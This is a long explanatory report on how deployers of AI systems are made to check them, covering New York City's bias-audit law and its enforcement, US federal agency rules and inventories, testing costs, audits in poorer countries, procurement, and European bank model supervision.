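Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.80. Another 30 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 130, or 31 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.62. If the tool passed all 30 instead, the ratio would be 1.08.

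If all the missing applicants belonged to a single group, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that this worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent. A published ratio of 0.85 therefore does not rule out a true ratio below 0.8.

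The audits also often leave unclear whose applicants the auditor examined. The law allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit based mostly or entirely on other firms' applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of the vendor HireVue's tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling gives small employers enough data to test, but it can't show what happens with a particular employer's jobs and cut-off.

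Auditors may use test data where real data are scarce, as they did in 16 per cent of the reports. At least one audit used scores from a random-number generator. Such scores differ between groups only by chance, so an audit based on them reveals nothing about the real tool.

Employers are also supposed to renew their audits every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 renewal for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using the tools, moved the report, or let the audit lapse.

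The researchers recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones. Each audit would also identify the version of the tool. This would have saved the researchers most of their searching, and it would stop employers from quietly replacing a bad result. But an employer that considers itself exempt would still have no audit to send.

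### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. For the first two years it mostly waited for complaints, and in testimony to the city council it described its policy as an "education-first approach". It had received no complaints by September 2024. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, says it had received two by mid-2025. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, say only that there were very few.

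In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report judging enforcement over those two years ineffective. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. In one case, the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer.

However, misrouting can't explain most of the lack of complaints. If real complaints were misrouted at the same rate, the two that arrived would imply only about eight attempts in two years. More likely, few applicants knew that software had scored them or that the employer should have told them.

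The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential breaches. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. (Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.) The department had an enforcement workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but according to DLA Piper it had used neither when deciding whether companies were in breach.

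Both reviews left out the employers most likely to be breaking the law. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so they had at least accepted that the law applied to them. The 17 potential breaches therefore show how much the department missed when it looked at published documents, but not how many employers should have published something and didn't.

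The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that hardly looks for breaches will find little evidence of them. The second is fairer, since a city department with many other laws to enforce can't inspect every employer's recruitment.

The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or to commit to investigating every potential breach the comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than the promises because there were only two complaints,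 so handling complaints better would do little.

### A more aggressive department since 2026

The department has since changed its approach under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450, according to *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. In September 2026, Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The same month, DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million to settle claims that it had broken the city's laws on delivery workers.

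The department has also warned companies about harmful uses of algorithms. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes an AI enforcement statement from three city agencies. WilmerHale's passage on Local Law 144 describes the law's requirements but doesn't mention any case brought under it, so it is too early to say that employers face much more risk than before.

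The new division has the expertise to review audits at least as well as the comptroller's staff did. Finding employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt will be harder, because somebody has to ask how recruiters use the scores and verify the answer. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, which the Cornell students could not do. Separately, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

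### Federal agencies and the April 2026 deadline

The federal rule applies to government bodies rather than private employers, and it requires much more than an audit. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, requires agencies to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. If an agency can't adequately reduce a system's risks, it must stop using the system. National security systems are exempt.

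According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to:

- test the system before deployment
- assess its likely impact
- monitor it for adverse effects
- train the people who use it and assess them
- have fail-safes that limit the harm if it goes wrong
- offer a consistent way to appeal
- let users give feedback.

Agencies also need an independent review. These practices largely carry over from a March 2024 Biden administration memorandum, so agencies had known about most of them for two years.

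The federal rule closes one of the gaps in New York's. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* explains that an agency must judge the impact of the AI's output whether or not a person oversees the final decision. An agency therefore can't exempt a system merely by adding a human reviewer.

But agencies still classify their own AI uses, and their methods differ. In their compliance plans for 2025, the Transportation Department described an expert committee that advises on each system's effects, and the Energy Department had a working group with a checklist. Three smaller agencies reported no high-impact uses and described only briefly how they would assess future ones. For nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies, reporters found neither the compliance plan nor the AI strategy that was due by the end of September.

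Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. In April 2026, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their latest inventories with earlier ones. The main results were:

| Agency | What it reported | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed high-impact uses, with all nine compliance fields filled in | – |
| Labor | One high-impact use; any that fell short paused or ended | – |
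| NASA | One high-impact use | Finished monitoring protocols and an independent review |
| State | Two high-impact uses, after retiring a third | Information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed high-impact use; a records system reclassified as not high-impact | Some of the required practices |
| Energy | Both deployed high-impact uses reclassified as not high-impact | A reply to questions |
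| General Services Administration | No uses ended for non-compliance | Risk levels in its inventory |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | No high-impact uses | – |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No reply to questions | An updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that the deadline had an effect. It moved four high-impact uses out of deployment, either back to an earlier stage or into retirement. Its deployed uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. Completing nine fields for each of 90 uses takes 810 entries, but a completed field, like a hospital's "yes" in the annual survey, doesn't show how good the test was.

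NASA's spokesperson said its one high-impact AI use had the proper safeguards, yet the agency's own inventory listed two practices as unfinished. The public could spot the contradiction because the inventory has a separate field for each practice instead of a single box marked "compliant".

### Reclassifying a system instead of testing it

The Energy Department's two systems were Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, and Copilot Studio, which lets staff build their own AI agents. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used both. Once the department had relabelled them, it did not have to apply any of the minimum practices to either.

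The new label may well be correct. An assistant that drafts emails and summarises meetings doesn't normally decide anything about people's rights, and whoever first called it high-impact may have been overcautious. But staff could use the same product to compare job applicants or draft safety procedures, so its name alone doesn't show whether a use is high-impact. The department changed the label around the deadline, when doing so saved it the most work, and didn't respond to FedScoop's request for comment. The inventory doesn't show whether the department was correcting a mistake or avoiding a duty.

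Agencies can also ask for a waiver, but hardly any appear to. To waive a practice, an agency has to conclude that following it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The one waiver that FedScoop describes lifted the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the Energy Department had already classified the tool as not high-impact. Waivers may be rare partly because reclassifying a tool exempts it from all the practices at once, and the agency doesn't have to argue that they would obstruct critical operations.

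The five departments without an update are more worrying than the relabelled office software. Agents at Homeland Security, one of the five, use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by comparing their faces with a database. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days because of a funding dispute, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown didn't excuse the missing update, since the deadline was no surprise.

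Homeland Security may have tested the app carefully and fallen behind only on publication. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so anyone the app misidentifies can't use the memorandum to demand proof of testing.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

In both New York and Washington, the deployer decides whether the rule applies to its system. If it decides that the rule doesn't apply, it can skip the work. Outsiders may then see only that a document is missing, which could mean an honest exemption, a convenient one or a breach.

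Classifications are easier to check in the federal system because agencies list AI uses in their inventories even when they don't consider them high-impact. That is how reporters could notice that Energy had changed its classification. A New York employer that decides its hiring assistant is exempt leaves no public record of having one. Requiring employers to list exempt tools and give a reason would not stop bad classifications, but it would give inspectors a record to check.

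The same problem has appeared in other audits in New York. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* summarises a review of state agencies, some of which weren't sure whether the state's AI policy covered their tools. The motor vehicles department had its own rules for overseeing AI but exempted its facial recognition system, even though the state's guidelines clearly count such systems as AI. City & State (2026) reports on another state audit, which criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city's technology office responded that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but the report could still omit the most important ones.

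There are good reasons to let deployers classify their own systems: they know how they use them, and no regulator could examine every spreadsheet and chatbot in a large city. Wright and colleagues accept that regulators commonly give companies this discretion. Self-classification works better when someone else has information that can expose a false answer. People calculate their own income tax, for example, but their employers and banks also report to the tax office. New York's department could learn much from a list of each vendor's local customers, but Local Law 144 places no duties on vendors.

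A missing audit also isn't always a failure. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law therefore protected applicants if the tool was biased, but they may have gained nothing if it was fair, because they went back to human recruiters whose pass rates nobody has to publish. Similarly, Labor's pausing of systems and Veterans Affairs' withdrawal of four may be the rule's greatest successes, or the agencies may have given up useful tools because documenting them was too much trouble.

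Lawmakers elsewhere have mostly not copied New York's audits. Colorado repealed its broader testing duties before they took effect. Cunningham and Witt describe a Connecticut law, due to apply from October 2027, that borrows from Local Law 144 but requires notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits. It also lets courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when someone sues for discrimination. An employer that tests its tool and fixes any bias it finds could therefore benefit in court from having done so, whereas in New York the safest course has often been to publish nothing. But Connecticut's notice duty will apply only where a tool's output is a substantial factor in the decision, and employers will again be the first to decide whether it is.

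## What does the work cost, and who can afford it?

A deployer that accepts its duty to check an AI system has to pay for an inventory of the systems in use, test data, specialist staff, outside testers, monitoring software, overseers' time and legal advice. The best-known official cost figures are for companies that build AI, so a deployer such as a hospital or employer has to estimate much of its own costs.

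### Where the money goes

A deployer has to know which AI systems it uses before it can budget for testing them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by the consultant Abhishek Sharma, draws on readiness assessments of about a dozen organisations. When he asks people there to name every AI system they use, they usually name three or four, and then someone from human resources mentions a screening tool on trial. Sharma advises small teams to finish an inventory of their systems, record why each one is or isn't high-risk, name overseers for the riskiest, and then check that monitoring, logs and incident reporting work. Most of this takes only staff time, but none of it requires measuring how often a system such as a hiring assistant is wrong.

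Measuring that takes specialists. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the cost of a technical expert in a national authority at about €30 an hour, or €60,000 a year. This looks low, since member states told the Commission that such experts are scarce and private companies compete for them. Outside help costs far more, with BSI (2025), a British certification body, charging €2,390 a day to assess an AI provider's quality management system. The pairs in Singapore's pilot often spent 50 to 100 hours on their tests, which would cost €1,500 to €3,000 at the Commission's hourly rate and roughly €15,000 to €30,000 at BSI's rate, assuming an eight-hour day.

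Overseers can cost much more than testing. The hospital group in the earlier example needed 8.3 full-time reviewers for its alarm. At €60,000 each, which is less than clinicians usually earn, they would cost about €500,000 a year. Halving the false alarms would save about €220,000 a year, so a test that helps the group find a better threshold could save many times what it costs.

One of the few official cost figures that covers deployers is for staff training. The Commission estimated that the AI Act's original literacy duty would cost a company up to €1,000 a year on average, on top of the training it would provide anyway. This is little more than a guess, because in a survey with 44 responses, 36 per cent of those who answered the question about cost expected to pay up to €10,000, and the Commission assumed the true average was much lower because large companies were overrepresented.

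### Most EU cost estimates are for providers

Most of the larger cost figures in European debates trace back to the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The think tank CEPS (2021), which worked on the study, estimated that a new quality management system, a company's procedures for controlling the quality of its products, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS replied that a company pays the full cost only if it doesn't already have such a system, and that only providers need one.

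Commission staff left this cost out of their estimate because most companies that make AI already have a quality management system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). This explains much of the gap between the competing totals. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) still cites Commission figures of up to €319,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards for a small or medium-sized firm that develops a high-risk system. An employer that uses a hiring assistant as sold wouldn't pay those costs.

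A deployer might pay part of the vendor's compliance costs through the licence price. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports the European Commission's estimate that the AI Act would add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, while the supporting study put the increase at up to 17 per cent. If the vendor raised its price by the same percentage, a €20,000 annual licence would cost €1,200 to €3,400 more.

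The 2021 study is a poor basis for estimating a deployer's share of compliance costs. Its calculation of the total did not distinguish between companies that provide AI and companies that use it, as the consultancy Intellera (2022) points out.

### The same test at a large group and a small hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to test a sepsis alarm and monitor it for a year. The staff salary and the outside tester's daily rate below come from the Commission and BSI, and the other figures are illustrative assumptions.

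| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data analyst | Half of a full-time post | €30,000 |
| Test data | Two doctors each review 300 records, at 10 minutes a record and €80 an hour | €8,000 |
| Outside tester | Five days at €2,390 | €11,950 |
| Monitoring software | One year's licence | €10,000 |
| Legal work | 40 hours at €150 | €6,000 |
| Total | | €65,950 |

A group of 20 hospitals with 400,000 admissions a year would pay about 16 cents per admission. A single hospital with 4,000 admissions would pay €16.49 for the same work. The group shouldn't rely entirely on a central test, because its hospitals have different patients. If it spent another €5,000 on a local check at each one, its cost would rise to 41 cents per admission, still only a fortieth of what the small hospital pays. (Overseers' time isn't in the table because it depends on the number of alerts.)

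The small hospital's results are also less precise, because it has only 80 sepsis cases a year to test on if 2 per cent of its patients develop it.

But a hospital that can't afford the full programme can still run a smaller test. One doctor could review the 80 sepsis cases and 80 other records in about 27 hours, and an analyst could compare them with the alarm's past scores in two weeks. At the same rates, this would cost about €4,500, or €1.13 per admission. The test probably wouldn't detect a small difference between groups of patients, but it would easily detect an alarm that missed two thirds of sepsis cases, as Epic's did at Michigan. The hospital would need the vendor to supply the past scores, and it would still have to pay for monitoring afterwards.

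### When the institution is the bottleneck

Money for testing doesn't help much if a deployer can't get permission, data or staff. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, describe two AI projects in a large national school system that were technically promising but stalled before wider use. All three work at the Philippine education department's AI research centre.

One project estimates young children's body measurements from ordinary photographs so schools can refer those who may need help. The team collected its first data and built an early model within two months. Getting approval and access to collect data at more schools then took over six months longer, and the school calendar limited when anyone could act on the results. About a dozen schools have used the system. Wider use depends partly on whether qualified people are available to take the referrals.

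The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for early signs of learning problems. The team had started with a different project but abandoned it because the necessary data weren't available. Before the new system could go beyond a limited pilot, internal reviewers wanted restrictions on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigmatising labels, consent procedures, referral routes and a plan for changes in leadership. They also wanted the team to compare the system with existing screening.

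Legara and colleagues propose that institutions check five things before deployment: approvals and fit with daily work, access to data, capacity for human oversight, funding beyond the pilot, and the legal basis. An institution would use the results to decide whether to stop, run a pilot or go further. Legara and colleagues don't combine the results into a score, which is sensible because a large budget can't make up for having no legal right to use the data.

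Two projects from one school system can't show how common these problems are. Problems with the model are also harder to separate from problems with the institution than Legara and colleagues suggest. Training data from too narrow a range of schools partly held back the photograph project, and that is also a weakness of the model. Still, getting access to more schools took the team at least three times as long as building an early version, and a better algorithm wouldn't have shortened the wait.

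### What US agencies learned from buying AI, and didn't share

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found similar obstacles in much richer institutions. Its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers 13 AI purchases by the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. The 13 purchases aren't a representative sample, but the auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved.

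They describe four trade-offs:

- An agency can define what it needs, which is slow but lets it write terms for AI, or accept what a vendor offers. GSA bought maintenance software that came with a chatbot it had never asked for.
- It can negotiate its own contract or use an existing one, which is faster but may lack the right terms.
- It can use ordinary federal contracts or more flexible agreements, which attract companies new to government work but carry a risk of less accountability and transparency.
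- It can buy AI as a product or as a continuing service. GAO often prefers a service because AI systems need repeated assessment.

Whether a system gets tested can depend on which contract the agency uses. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. It used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, then found that it couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award. FEMA's choice was understandable, since leaders at Veterans Affairs said new contracts can take two years.

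Officials at all four agencies and the Commerce Department reported a shortage of technical experts. A team buying software to assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to set criteria for comparing vendors. Prices were also hard to judge. The Army rejected a proposal for targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. In January 2023, Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Officials didn't write down any lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that a system for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling.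 They told the vendor but didn't document the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere.

The White House budget office wants agencies to share such knowledge through an online repository run by GSA. The four agencies weren't ready to contribute because their policies didn't require staff to collect lessons. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to change this, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

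### Who pays for audits in the Global South?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in ten years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. By contrast, the British government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom in 2024.

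Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the underlying problem is funding, and that people with the skills will appear once somebody requires audits and pays for them. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion but allocates less than 0.5% of it, or at most $21 million, to oversight and governance. The audits and assessments by their own organisation, Eticas, were small and inexpensive, and each happened because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme decided to pay for it.

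One of these audits examined a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country to find those at risk. Its developers reported a high AUC of 0.94, but at the threshold that triggered alerts, the system missed about a quarter of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its training data included no one of those ages. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

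The Inter-American Development Bank did publish another audit, of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when patients may deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were correct for 67.9 per cent of the men it flagged but only 39.3 per cent of the women. The auditors used 2,874 records from one hospital.

These cases show that a funder can make an audit happen, but not that funding is enough. Amnesty International had the resources to audit a data-matching system used by the Indian state of Telangana but couldn't get access to it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity the binding constraint, since a landslide warning is useful only if officials can get it to the village in time. Their funding argument is strongest for the audit itself, because acting on the results takes the staff and referral routes that the school projects lacked.

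They also have a commercial interest in the answer, because Eticas would benefit if funders required more audits. They may still be right, and few others have worked on this subject for as long.

### Shared tests and accredited testers

Deployers can save money by sharing tests of anything they have in common. GSA's USAi platform gives federal agencies access to several companies' chatbots, and its staff run the same set of tests on the leading models over time, partly to find out whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. Taxpayers fund these tests once instead of at every agency. However, GSA negotiates government-wide deals with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so it has some reason to want their models to do well.

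The Commission has estimated that pooling experts could save regulators about €3.7 million a year. It compared having 55 staff in its own AI Office supervise certain systems built on general-purpose models with having at least 117 staff do so across the member states. The larger number assumes a team of ten in each of ten countries and one person in each of the other 17. The Commission was arguing for more powers for its own office, but the basic reasoning also applies to 20 hospitals that each want to hire an analyst.

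A shared service has to be easy to use. In a 2025 consultation, 14 companies told the European Commission that heavy paperwork was the main reason they didn't use any of the EU's support schemes for AI, which include testing facilities. Even with a shared service, each deployer would still need its own local check.

Accreditation could help deployers that buy testing privately avoid incompetent testers. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2022 survey in which only 37 per cent of people who said they worked in algorithmic auditing had ever taken part in an audit. But accreditation doesn't remove the main conflict of interest, which is that the deployer pays the tester and can choose a different one next year. An accreditation body could reduce this pressure on testers by inspecting a sample of their reports, including those that clients decided not to publish. Testers would probably pass the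 cost of inspection on to their customers.

Buyers also need to check what a certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, certifies an organisation's procedures and documents, not how any particular system behaves. A small hospital that pays for a tester with this certificate may therefore get good documentation without good testing.

### Registries that pool results

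A registry could save a small deployer from paying to discover a fault that someone else has already found. FEMA's observation about dwellings would have been a useful entry, and an official could have written it in perhaps an hour. The host organisation pays to run the registry, while contributors spend staff time on it and may get nothing back. GAO's findings suggest that few people will contribute unless their employer requires it.

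Medicine provides the best evidence that a requirement can work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov tripled within two years after medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005. Among large, publicly funded trials in cardiology, the share reporting a positive result fell from 57 per cent before registration became mandatory to 8 per cent afterwards. Research changed in other ways over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it makes it harder for researchers to change a trial's question after seeing the results.

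An AI registry would need the same protection, because a hospital has little reason to report that it used a faulty alarm for two years, and a vendor would prefer customers to report only successes. If deployers had to register a test before running it, other buyers could at least see which results were missing. Each entry would also need the system's version, the threshold and a description of the patients or applicants, so that readers could tell whether the result applied to them.

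### Vendor-paid tests and purchasing conditions

A vendor with 500 hospital customers can pay for local tests more easily than its smallest customer can. It will probably recover the money through its prices, which spreads the cost over all its customers. But the vendor wants its product to pass, so it could choose a favourable hospital, tune the system to the test cases or delay a bad report.

A hospital can let the vendor pay for a test without letting it run the test. Under the White House budget office's guidance on buying AI, agencies' test data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data in real use. A hospital could follow the same rule, choose the tester itself and receive the report directly. The Robot Laura audit relied on hospital records that the developer had supplied, even though a development bank commissioned it.

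The buyer has to settle this before it signs, as FEMA discovered. Officials running Maven, a military project that uses AI to analyse satellite and aerial images, also found that their early contracts lacked the requirements they needed to hold vendors to account, and they added more specific ones later. They also gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. The government paid for those trials, but it had more leverage than it would have had after choosing one vendor, because the vendors were still competing for its business.

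Conditions like these take little work to copy once somebody has drafted them. GSA reused terms that had worked in earlier purchases, and officials elsewhere told GAO they would welcome vetted terms. A small hospital has little bargaining power alone, but it could buy through a group contract that already includes a right to test. If the group contract omits that right, every member has the same problem as FEMA.

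Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to use their money in the same way. They estimate that roughly a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for development, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. The funder would pay for the audit as part of the project. Because the funder might want to hide a bad result, they recommend agreeing on publication before anyone knows the findings. If the institutions behind the child-welfare system had done so, caseworkers could have learned in 2020 how many children it missed.

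### Lighter duties for small firms

Governments can also reduce costs by requiring less of small organisations. The amended EU law, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, simplifies documentation for small and mid-sized firms. In its proposal, the Commission estimated that this would save a mid-sized company about €2,000 per high-risk system, a quarter of the €8,000 it would otherwise spend on documentation and providing information. These savings again go mainly to providers, and don't make it cheaper for a small hospital to find 80 sepsis cases and have a doctor review them.

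Such relief makes most sense for a firm like the forty-person company that accidentally became a provider by using a chatbot to rank applicants. A full quality management system would cost it at least €4,800 per employee on CEPS's figures, far more than it could reasonably spend on sorting a few dozen CVs, so it would do better to stop using the chatbot for this.

Exempting small deployers from testing is harder to justify, because it would put their patients and applicants at risk. A missed case of sepsis is just as dangerous in a hospital with 4,000 admissions as in one with 20,000. Lawmakers could instead exempt small hospitals from most of the paperwork but still require something like the €4,500 test, with public money for hospitals that can't afford it.

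## What does bank supervision show about delegated checking?

Banks have a longer record of delegated checking than hospitals or employers. They use models to decide who gets a loan, detect money laundering and estimate how much they could lose. They often buy these models from vendors. Regulators expect each bank to check whether its models work, and can send inspectors to see whether it has done so.

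In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997. It issued further guidance in 2000, on validating models, according to a letter from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In 2011 the two agencies wrote SR 11-7, the guidance that governed banks' work with models for the next 15 years. It covered building, using and governing models as well as validating them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third main bank regulator, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

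### How a bank checks a model it can't open

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 but kept its main steps. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. The inventory should help it understand its models' combined and individual risks, because models that rely on the same data can all go wrong at once. The bank then decides how much each model matters, based on the model's purpose and how much business depends on it. It may do little more than monitor a minor model.

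Validation normally comes before first use. SR 11-7 called for most of this work to be done by people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Both versions of the guidance call for "effective challenge", which takes expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

Validators first examine whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. They also monitor whether it still performs well as customers, products and markets change, and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If 300 default, the model may be wrong, or a recession may have hurt all the borrowers at once, and the validators have to work out which.

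The guidance still applies when a bank buys a model whose code, data or method it may never see. The bank, or an outside firm it hires, should learn what it can about the design and development data, track the model's results, and justify any changes the bank makes to suit its business. For models that are hard to examine from the inside, the Federal Reserve suggests comparing them with other models. A bank can also test a credit score without knowing how it is calculated, by comparing default rates at each score. If borrowers who score 700 default more often than those who score 650, the score is ranking them wrongly.

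As with the employer's hiring assistant, this detects a fault without explaining it. The guidance also doesn't require the vendor to answer the bank's questions, so a bank's main leverage is that it can buy from another vendor.

### What European inspectors found

American regulators keep their examinations of individual banks confidential. The best public evidence on how well banks check their models comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's most significant banks.

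With the ECB's approval, these banks can use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses. This gives them a conflict of interest, since a model that estimates less risk lets the bank hold less capital. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators worried that banks' models were producing different estimates for similar risks.

The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports on 200 on-site investigations that supervisors carried out at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. These banks held more than 85 per cent of the assets of all the banks the ECB directly supervises. The supervisors recorded over 5,800 findings, about 29 per investigation, and rated about 30 per cent of them as severe.

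| Type of model | Investigations | How often inspectors made at least one severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and smaller firms | 85 | 67% on the chance of default; 95% on the loss after a default |
| Loans to larger firms, financial institutions and specialised projects | 76 | 96% on one or both of these estimates |
| Market risk (losses on traded assets) | 31 | About 60% on the main method |
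| Counterparty risk (losses when the other party to a trade defaults) | 8 | 60% on validation and governance |

These figures probably make the average credit model look worse than it was, because the ECB chose to review models that covered the most lending or whose performance raised doubts. Some findings arose because national regulators had interpreted the rules differently, and others concerned missing documents. The ECB concluded that banks could generally keep using their models, though with restrictions on some of them.

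But many of the faults affected the results. For example, a bank has to estimate its long-run default rate by averaging the rates for each year. Inspectors several times found the rate calculated by dividing total defaults by total borrowers instead. The ECB illustrates this mistake with an imaginary bank that grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years, while its yearly default rate falls from 5.0 to 2.3 per cent. The average of the seven rates is 3.1 per cent. Dividing the bank's 280 defaults by the 10,300 borrowers it counted over the seven years gives only 2.7 per cent, because the later years, when default rates were lower, have more borrowers and so count for more. That understates the risk by about 11.5 per cent.

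The choice of years can matter even more. In another of the ECB's examples, the average default rate is 1.6 per cent for 2005 to 2017 but 0.8 per cent for 2013 to 2017, a period that leaves out the crisis. A reader who saw only the final estimate would have no reason to suspect either problem.

### How much risk had the banks missed?

The ECB followed the investigations with 253 decisions, some of which it was still issuing when it published the report. Of these, 74 per cent restricted how a bank could use a model or required the bank to adjust the model's results. The ECB estimated that these restrictions, together with model changes it approved during the review, would raise the banks' risk-weighted assets by €275 billion, or 12 per cent of the total covered by the investigated models. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and other exposures, adjusted for how risky they are. Banks must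 hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of them, so the increase would require at least €22 billion more capital.

The €275 billion partly reflects precaution, although a press release from the ECB (2021) put it down to banks having more risk than they had estimated. Where a bank's data were too poor to support an estimate, the ECB often imposed a standard value as a precaution, and nobody knew the right figure. But the total also leaves out most of the repairs that banks still had to make and the improvements they made before the inspectors arrived. Several banks also withdrew planned changes to models once they realised the changes wouldn't pass.

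The ECB also reports that banks' estimates of their losses on loans to large companies became more alike, partly because it simulated the effect of giving many banks the same minimum value. This greater similarity doesn't show that the new estimates predict losses better, which would take years of further defaults to establish.

### The banks already had validators

Inspectors found these faults even though the banks had to have their own independent validators. The ECB separately reviewed how 55 banks managed their credit models, and told every bank that some of its practices fell short. It made 45 formal findings at 21 of the banks, and 14 of the findings concerned internal validation, more than any other topic. Banks often lacked suitable tests, or thresholds for deciding when a result was bad enough to act on. At some banks the validators weren't independent enough, and some internal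 audit teams had too few skilled staff.

The ECB doesn't accuse banks of underestimating risk on purpose. Still, validators work for an organisation that benefits when a model passes, and some probably saw the bank's usual method as normal. An inspector who had seen the same calculation at 20 other banks would more easily notice that one bank's method was unusual.

Internal validation was still useful, because the ECB used validators' reports to help choose which models to inspect. The review had no comparison group of banks without validators, so it can't show how many faults validation prevented.

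### What gave the inspectors their power

The inspectors worked on the banks' premises, interviewed staff and used standard data requests and tests. Experts from another country's regulator usually checked their reports, so that similar faults led to similar findings. The ECB concluded that visits were the most effective way to find weaknesses, although they cost much more than reading a bank's documents.

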